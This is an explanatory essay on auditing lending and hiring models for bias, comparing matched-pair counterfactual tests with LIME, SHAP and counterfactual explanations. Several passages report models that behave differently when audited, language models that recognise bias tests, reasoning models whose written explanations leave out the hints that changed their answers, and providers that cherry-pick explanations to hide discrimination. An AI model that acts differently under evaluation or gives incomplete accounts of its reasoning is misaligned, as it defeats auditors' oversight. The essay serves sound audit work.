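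The published figures imply that about 355 decisions flipped, roughly 225 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. The models answered each version only once, with some randomness switched on, so any single pair could have flipped by chance. The evidence is the imbalance across all the pairs, and the example only illustrates it.

### How far to trust the automated findings

Of the 52 published intervals, 17 include zero, which seems to contradict the claim that all 52 findings are significant. The likely reason is that Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the intervals with the Agresti–Caffo method, which is designed for two separate groups and doesn't account for the pairing. A matched-pairs interval for the religion effect would run from about 2.2 to 5.2 points, instead of 0.4 to 7.0. The 17 findings are therefore probably better supported than their intervals suggest.

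The edits are a more serious weakness. The quality check removed 235 of 556 candidate factors (42%) because the paired versions also differed in something else that mattered. In a pair meant to differ in school prestige, one résumé listed a bachelor's degree from Harvard and the other a two-year degree from a community college. Résumés edited to show an older applicant also showed a longer career, and longer résumés also listed more achievements.

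Some doubtful edits probably got through. When one researcher rated 75 pairs by hand, 80% of the scores were within one point of the model's, but a single point can separate an acceptable pair from a confounded one. In a published example about tone, the applicant asks for money to "take a nice vacation" in the casual version but describes a "much-needed" vacation for the family in the formal one, a difference a lender might care about. Other edits create unlikely people, such as a Hindu applicant called Miguel Garcia in the religion test.

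Arcuschin and colleagues checked the method by secretly instructing a model to favour certain applicants, and detected 34 of 40 planted biases. But the instructions told the model to always approve one kind of applicant and reject the other, so the check shows that the method can find a blatant rule, but not that it can reliably find an effect of 2 points. When they ran the method five times on one model's loan decisions, it found an effect of gender every time and of minority ethnicity only twice, though no run contradicted another.

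It seems doubtful that the effect sizes are lower bounds, as the researchers describe them. They reason that strict thresholds hide borderline cases. Such thresholds do hide small effects altogether, but the effects that pass are more likely than others to have been overestimated by luck. A factor that fails the threshold may also still matter. When the researchers rewrote the edits for nine hiring factors and retested them on Gemma 3 12B, the five that had not been significant shifted decisions by 0.9 to 3.1 points, at least as much as the four that had been.

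A search for everything that drives a model's decisions also needs to include the factors that the procedure discards because the model's responses mention them. In one follow-up test, proficiency in English raised the rate of positive hiring decisions by 21.5 points, far more than any of the 52 findings. English proficiency isn't among those findings because 79% of the model's responses cited it.

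The study cost $5,043, or about $97 per finding. The models gave 2.29 million answers to edited applications, which would take about 2.7 days at ten a second. At the study's average prices, testing one factor with 2,500 pairs costs about $8 for the answers and $3 for writing the pairs. The cost per finding is higher because most factors tested produced no finding.

### Names that carry more than one signal

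A name can suggest social class as well as ethnicity, so a model that favours Emily over Lakisha may be responding to either. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names that were much more common in one racial group on Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked 30 people about each one and dropped names, such as Maurice and Jerome, that many didn't associate with the expected race. They also compared each name's callback rate with the education of mothers who gave their children that name, and found little relationship. This makes class an unlikely explanation for their result, but it doesn't rule out other associations.

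Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design can't separate race from class. An investigator can do better by varying the two independently. Each name would appear on some applications that state a working-class background and on others that state a wealthy one, and a factorial analysis would estimate both effects and their interaction. The investigator needs several names per group in any case, because one name may have associations of its own. The conclusion should also stay close to the evidence, so "the model rates applications with these names lower" is safer than "the model rates Black applicants lower".

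Tests based on names have given conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews studies in which language models gave worse advice to people with names associated with minorities and women, favoured White over Hispanic applicants in hiring, or favoured White women. Arcuschin and colleagues found that five of the seven models they tested favoured Black-sounding names in hiring, by 2.7 to 5.1 points. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons by race and gender was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, their interval for the gap was only −0.5 to 0.2 points.

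The models, instructions and résumés all differed, so these results can all be correct. The choice of cases may also have contributed to the different results, because Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 basic profiles in each field, and if few were close to the cutoff, changing the name was unlikely to reverse a decision. Their null result applies to those profiles and does not cover race conveyed in other ways. The same review cites evidence that models make racist decisions from dialect alone and that the prose of résumés without names can reveal identity.

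Another mistake in the same study shows why pairing matters. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black applicants appeared to do 0.32 points worse. But the two groups had received different applications, and the difference shrank to 0.01 when the comparison used the same applications for both.

### Traits that cannot change alone

Some factors are tied to others by logic or biology. A 25-year-old can't have 30 years of experience, and a man can't be pregnant. EQUITRIAGE excluded 22 cases from its gender comparisons because they involved pregnancy or conditions such as prostate complaints. That keeps the pairs realistic but leaves the model's treatment of those patients untested.

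Another option is to choose a range in which the trait can vary independently. To test age, the group could give both applicants 12 years of relevant experience and make one 38 and the other 52. The older applicant will have 14 more years to account for, so the group should explain them in a way that has no bearing on the job, or leave out dates. When two traits can't be separated, the investigator can change them together and report one combined effect, as the Rotterdam reporters did with linked inputs.

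When a detail conveys more than one thing, related comparisons can sometimes show which one matters. Speaking Spanish is a skill, but it may also suggest an applicant's ethnicity. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore also tested French, German and Mandarin, with 200 pairs for each language on four models. Spanish raised the rate of positive decisions by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German changed it by between −2.5 and 2.0 points. Mandarin raised it by 5.5 points on one model and by much less on the others. This suggests that the models were not simply favoring applicants who speak a second language. But none of these effects passed the corrected threshold, so the evidence for an ethnic component is weak.

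### Factors nobody thought to test

A test can only reveal the effect of a factor that someone has named. If the first lender also used applicants' postcodes, a perfect experiment on income, debt and residence wouldn't show it, because the postcode would stay the same within every pair. A language model can suggest more factors to test, but its suggestions may also omit the relevant one. Arcuschin and colleagues' software accepts suggestions from people too, and those who know the business or have received its decisions may name factors that don't stand out in 30 sample applications.

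Past decisions can also suggest factors to test, even where they can't establish causes. An investigator who finds a factor this way should test it on new pairs of inputs. Otherwise, a chance pattern that suggested the factor will also appear to confirm it.

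## How explanations and tests compare

One way to judge an explanation is to change an input and see whether the output moves as the explanation led people to expect. For the refused applicant, who has low income and high debt and scores 20, the table compares the actual changes with what a reader would predict by taking each coefficient or attribution as the number of points she would gain by changing that input:

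| | High income | Low debt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual change | +30 | +10 | +60 |
| LIME, width 0.5 | +30.4 | +10.4 | +40.8 |
| Shapley values, compared with the applicant who scores 80 | +40 | +20 | +60 |
| Shapley values, compared with all eight applicants | +17.5 | +7.5 | +25 |

LIME is almost exactly right about each single change but underestimates the effect of both together by 19 points. The first set of Shapley values is off by 10 points on each single change but right about both together, because the attributions have to add up to the gap between 20 and 80. The second set is wrong about all three. All of these results were calculated correctly, but Shapley values divide up a difference from a reference rather than forecast what a change will do. Four of the nine people Xuan and colleagues interviewed nevertheless read them as forecasts. Three extra queries would have given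 the correct figures.

### When explanations conflict

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) gave the first detailed account of how often explanation methods contradict each other. It reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Almost all of them (22) said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found the results in conflict. The data scientists were concerned when the methods picked different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another explanation of the same denial.

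Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. The simplest is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common, and stricter versions also require the same rank or sign. For the refused applicant, LIME ranks income first, but Shapley values rank debt first if nine in ten of the reference applicants have low income and low debt. With k = 2, both explanations then select income and debt, so they score 1 on the simplest measure and 0 on the version that requires the same rank.

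The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. Gradients measure how steeply the output changes with each input. For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk groups from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave rankings that ran in opposite directions for several defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs put the same word at the same rank for fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large regions, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

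In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners (24 elsewhere in the paper) looked at pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition. The paper's headline figure, that 86% had only arbitrary rules for settling conflicts or didn't know how to settle them, comes from 14 people. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no answer, and two used measures such as fidelity.

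The percentage means little with so few people, but choosing by intuition is still a problem. People examine a model because it may be doing something strange, and an explanation that reveals this will look wrong to them. In a survey Stefanowski describes, 148 people picked the best explanations of how a network recognized animals. Some of their choices correlated strongly with the body parts they had said they expected to matter, such as an elephant's trunk. They could have picked an explanation that highlighted the trunk even if the network had relied on the background.

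Later work suggests that some conflicts have no solution. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose income and savings are nearly interchangeable, and a lender trains two equally accurate models, one relying more on income and the other on savings. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and savings first for the other, but a stable ranking gives the same order for both. A complete ranking must put one input ahead of the other, so ties aren't allowed. One compromise is to average over an ensemble of models, and the paper identifies a method called DASH as the best of this kind.

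The result matters to someone who wants to know which inputs are important for predicting repayment in general, but much less to someone investigating one lender's model. The investigator doesn't need a ranking that would stay the same if the model were retrained, and can submit applications that differ only in savings to find out whether the model responds to savings.

### Explanations that hide a driver

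The conflicts above are unintentional, but a company can also deliberately design a model to produce misleading explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a biased model can produce explanations that look unbiased. The model treats real applicants unfairly but returns harmless outputs for the unrealistic cases that LIME and SHAP submit. The same trick can conceal discrimination in partial dependence plots.

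Matched pairs are harder to fool because both versions can be realistic applications, which the model has to treat like any others. A developer who knew what an audit looked like could still make the model behave well during one. The language models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested often recognised requests with near-identical candidates as bias tests, so investigators should make their test cases look like ordinary traffic.

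Selective disclosure requires no tampering with the model at all. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call a counterfactual explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best one available by the provider's own criterion. In one of their examples, a lender refuses a woman of 30 who has a temporary job and earns €25,000. Among the changes that would get her the loan are these:

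- earning €28,000 and being a man, which changes two inputs;
- earning €26,000, having a permanent job and being 31, which changes three.

If the lender prefers explanations with the fewest changes, it should give her the first, which reveals that sex affects its decisions. But after seeing the list, it can announce that it ranks explanations by distance, with every input rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The second is slightly closer by that measure (1.025 against 1.044), so the lender can give her that one and truthfully say that it followed its stated rule. Both criteria are standard in the field.

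In a simulation, Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could catch a provider that kept sex, marital status and family relationship out of its explanations. The auditor had the model, the code, the random seeds and the provider's stated criterion for choosing counterfactuals. When the provider claimed to choose the closest counterfactual, the first ten cases exposed it. When it claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, none of the first ten cases exposed it, but 8 of the first 100 did. If 8% of cases would expose a provider, an auditor who checks ten at random has a 43% chance of finding none of them, and would need to check 36 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

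Random variation also makes a provider's cherry-picking harder to detect. Hinns and colleagues ran a search whose counterfactuals depend on its random seed, with and without the ban on sensitive inputs. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted search needed fewer changes on average, even though banning inputs should make the explanations worse. An auditor therefore can't recognise a restricted search by looking for poorer results. Even with full access to the stated procedure, an auditor can't see the runs that a provider discarded. Hinns and colleagues conclude that regulators should prioritise fixed, reproducible procedures over trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

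An auditor who only wants to know whether sex affects the decisions can avoid the problem by changing the applicant's sex on a sample of applications and comparing the results, without using the provider's explanations. A company could also cherry-pick tests, which is another reason to fix the plan in advance and report every result.

### An impossibility theorem

Even carefully calculated attributions can fail to predict the effect of changing an input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for every method that is complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the full difference between the model's outputs for the case and the reference, as the first Shapley axiom requires. When a model adds up one curve per input, a linear method bases each input's attribution on that input's curve alone. SHAP and Integrated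 Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the model's gradients along a straight path from the reference to the case.

Suppose four models score applicants on years in work alone. The applicant has worked for 10 years, and the reference is someone who has worked for 20. Because there is only one input, completeness means its attribution must equal the applicant's score minus the reference score.

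| Model | 9 years | 10 years | 11 years | 20 years | Attribution | Effect of one more year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 30 | 32 | 50 | −20 | +2 |
| B | 32 | 30 | 28 | 50 | −20 | −2 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50 | −20 | 0 |
| D | 28 | 30 | 32 | 10 | +20 | +2 |

Models A, B and C give the applicant the same attribution, but another year of work would help her under A, hurt her under B and make no difference under C. Models A and D respond identically to any small change in her case, but their attributions have opposite signs. The attribution depends on how the model scores someone with 20 years in work, which doesn't show how one more year would affect her.

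The theorem extends this to models with any number of inputs, under two assumptions:

1. The input can take a continuous range of values around the case, and some of the reference data lie outside the range of changes in question.
2. The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way near the case and to follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

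The proof uses models that respond to only one input. For these models, completeness and linearity make that input's attribution equal to the output for the case minus the average output for the reference. Bilodeau and colleagues can give the attribution any value by changing the model's outputs away from the case, without changing its behaviour near the case, so any attribution is compatible with any local behaviour.

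They state the result in the language of statistical testing:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose a rule uses only the attribution to decide whether another year of work would lower the score. Its sensitivity is its lowest success rate among models where the extra year would lower the score, and its specificity is its lowest success rate among models where it wouldn't. If the sensitivity is 80%, the specificity can be at most 20%. Answering "yes" at random 80% of the time, without looking at the attribution, would do just as well.

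### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP is wrong about any particular model. Most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the lender's formula, whose inputs have only two values each, though Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof works for inputs with more than a few values. It doesn't cover LIME, because LIME describes the area around the case without comparing the case with a distant reference. An attribution is still correct about what it measures. For example, years in work do explain why the applicant scores 20 points less than the reference under models A, B and C.

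Using a simple model gives only limited protection against misleading attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a family of curves with one input and one adjustable number, too simple for the theorem to apply. Under the conditions they set, the attribution had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) separately proves that, for very simple functions, one group of correlated inputs is enough to make methods that score each input separately fail. It proposes giving the group a single score.

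Someone who asks a precise question can get a reliable answer by querying the model. In the table, a query at 11 years separates models A, B and C immediately. Bilodeau and colleagues also work out how many queries it takes to discover whether a model responds to an input at all, if there is a limit to how steeply its output can change:

chance of detecting a response = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest change in output worth detecting, δ is how far the input may move, L is the steepness limit and n is the number of queries. Five queries have a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of detecting a 1% change in output when the input moves by up to 5% and L is 1. A model that ignores the input never causes a false alarm, provided it always gives the same answer to the same case.

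If ten inputs may change together, the number of queries rises to roughly 20,000 for a chance of over 90%. At ten queries a second, that still takes only about half an hour, but the query count grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The direct approach needs so few queries because the tester names one input in advance.

### Scoring explanations against real changes

Bilodeau and colleagues checked the theory on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and chose 20 cases. For each case, they raised and lowered one input by up to a tenth of its range and recorded the outputs. They then asked whether the explanations could have predicted that raising the input would increase the output, or that the output was unusually sensitive to that input.

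SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and two gradient methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks and no better on others. On images, every method was close to guessing. The experiments favour local methods because the changes were small, and the tabular networks were small too. But people often use explanations to predict this kind of change.

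Changing an idea in a text takes more work than changing a number. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark called CEBaB from short restaurant reviews. Writers edited each review to change the opinion expressed about one aspect (food, service, ambience or noise) and left the others alone. Comparing a model's predicted star ratings for the original and edited reviews shows the real effect of, say, bad service. If the prediction falls from four stars to two and an explanation method estimates the effect at half a star, the method is off by 1.5 stars. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) had already proposed scoring explanation methods such as LIME against counterfactuals.

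These benchmarks can only score explanations of the factors their designers chose to edit, and a careless edit makes a good explanation look bad. Their advantage over most alternatives is that the correct answer comes from the model. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on automatic ways to evaluate explanations, sorted the measures into 41 groups, and found no consensus on which to use. They also point out that when an explanation looks odd, people can't tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. Changing the input in question would often show which is at fault.

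High fidelity isn't enough either. Stefanowski cites experiments in which Guidotti compared explanations with rules he knew in advance. As the number of inputs grew, methods that produce rules failed to find all the inputs involved, while methods that score inputs missed some relevant ones and gave others the wrong weight.

### A change on the form and a change in the world

A test can also measure the wrong thing, because changing an input on a form may not have the same effect as changing the fact behind it. *Counterfactual explainability of black-box prediction models* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) gives two examples of explanations that mislead because they don't account for how the inputs came about.

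Their first example is easiest to picture with coins. One input to a model is how a coin landed, and the other is whether it matched a second coin whose result nobody recorded. The model returns the second input and ignores the first. Knowing how the first coin landed doesn't help predict whether the two match, so the first input appears unrelated to the output. But turning the first coin over would change whether they match, so the output would change every time.

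In the second example, two inputs always have the same value because one YouTube channel copies another's videos. A method that uses only the data might reasonably split the credit for the predicted revenue equally between the two inputs, though all of it belongs to the original channel.

Similarly, suppose a lending model uses an applicant's credit card limit but not her income, and her bank sets that limit according to her income. A matched pair that differs only in income will get identical decisions. If she received a pay rise, however, the bank would raise her limit and she might get the loan. An auditor who wants to know which inputs the model uses should therefore hold the limit fixed, but an applicant who wants to know whether a pay rise would help needs a test that lets it change. A counterfactual test can mislead as badly as an attribution if nobody says whether the limit was held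 fixed.

Gao and Zhao propose a measure that takes such links into account by redrawing an input at random and seeing how much the output changes. When no input affects another, the measure equals half the permutation importance, calculated from squared changes in output, divided by the output's variance. For the lender's score, that is 425 / 525, or 81%, for income and 125 / 525, or 24%, for debt. When inputs do affect each other, redrawing one also changes those that depend on it, so the result depends on which inputs the investigator believes affect which. For one model that multiplies two inputs, Gao and Zhao get 0 and 1 if the first input affects the second, 1 and 0 if the second affects the first, and 1 and 1 if neither affects the other. Querying the model can't show which result is right, because that depends on how the inputs arise in the world.

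### Reasons that language models give

A language model can generate reasons for refusing a loan, but those reasons are another output and may leave out factors that affected the decision. Investigators can check them by changing the prompt and seeing whether the decision changes.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' explanations mention what changed their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint, and corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models mentioned it less often on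 harder questions.

Newer models have replaced both, and exam questions with planted hints differ from real decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues' loan tests are closer to real decisions. In those tests, Claude Sonnet 4 seldom cited religion in the decisions that changed when the applicant's religion did. But the tests can't show how often stated reasons are incomplete, because the procedure discarded factors that the models usually mentioned.

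Investigators can also check a reason the model does give. If a language model that follows the lender's formula blames the refused applicant's debt, resubmitting her application with low debt will produce another refusal. But when a model has two reasons that are each enough for a refusal, removing only one won't change the decision, so the investigator should change them separately and then together.

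Stated reasons are still a good source of factors to test. Proficiency in English, which Arcuschin and colleagues' models often cited in hiring, did have a large effect. But a factor shouldn't be left out of testing just because the model's reasoning doesn't mention it.

### What explanations do better

Explanations can suggest factors that nobody had thought to test. Stefanowski describes a network that judged whether people in photographs were smiling and consistently classified those wearing neckties as not smiling. His group examined what the network relied on using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output. Neckties were strongly correlated with gender in the photographs, so the network could use them as a proxy for it. Someone working from a list of protected traits would have tested gender and age, but might never have thought of neckties. Similarly,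 LIME revealed that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting".

In both cases the explanation was useful because it was specific enough to check. An investigator could edit the neckties out of some photographs and see whether the network changed its answers. Stefanowski's group went further and used several methods to remove the unwanted concept from the network without retraining it. Most worked, and some measures of fairness improved. Both the removal methods and the kind of saliency map the group chose required access to the network's internals.

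Explanations also address one person's case. A finding that the lender approves newcomers 2 percentage points less often does not explain why it refused a particular newcomer. If the model always gives the same answer to the same case, a few queries based on her application can serve as both an explanation and a test. For example, a search might find that she would have been approved with a high income. This is a counterfactual explanation, and anyone who can query the model can confirm it by submitting the altered application. Explanations and tests conflict only when people treat an explanation as proof of something nobody has checked.

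### Choosing a method

| Purpose | Start with | Then | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring an unfamiliar model | Permutation importance and ICE curves on realistic cases, and local explanations of a few decisions | Test the factors that stand out on new matched pairs | Reporting a ranking as if it showed what a change would do |
| Debugging a model | Local explanations of its mistakes, at several settings, and the model's internals if available | Change the suspected input alone, before and after the repair | Trusting the explanation that best fits expectations |
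| Checking for discrimination | A counterfactual test planned in advance, covering each protected trait, likely proxies and combinations of traits | Use explanations, past records and affected people to suggest further factors, and test those on new pairs | Relying on examples or explanations that the company selected |
| Answering an applicant | A check that her data are correct, then several counterfactual explanations for her own case | Submit each altered application to confirm the result, letting linked inputs change as they would in life | Giving her an attribution without its reference, or only the most convenient counterfactual |
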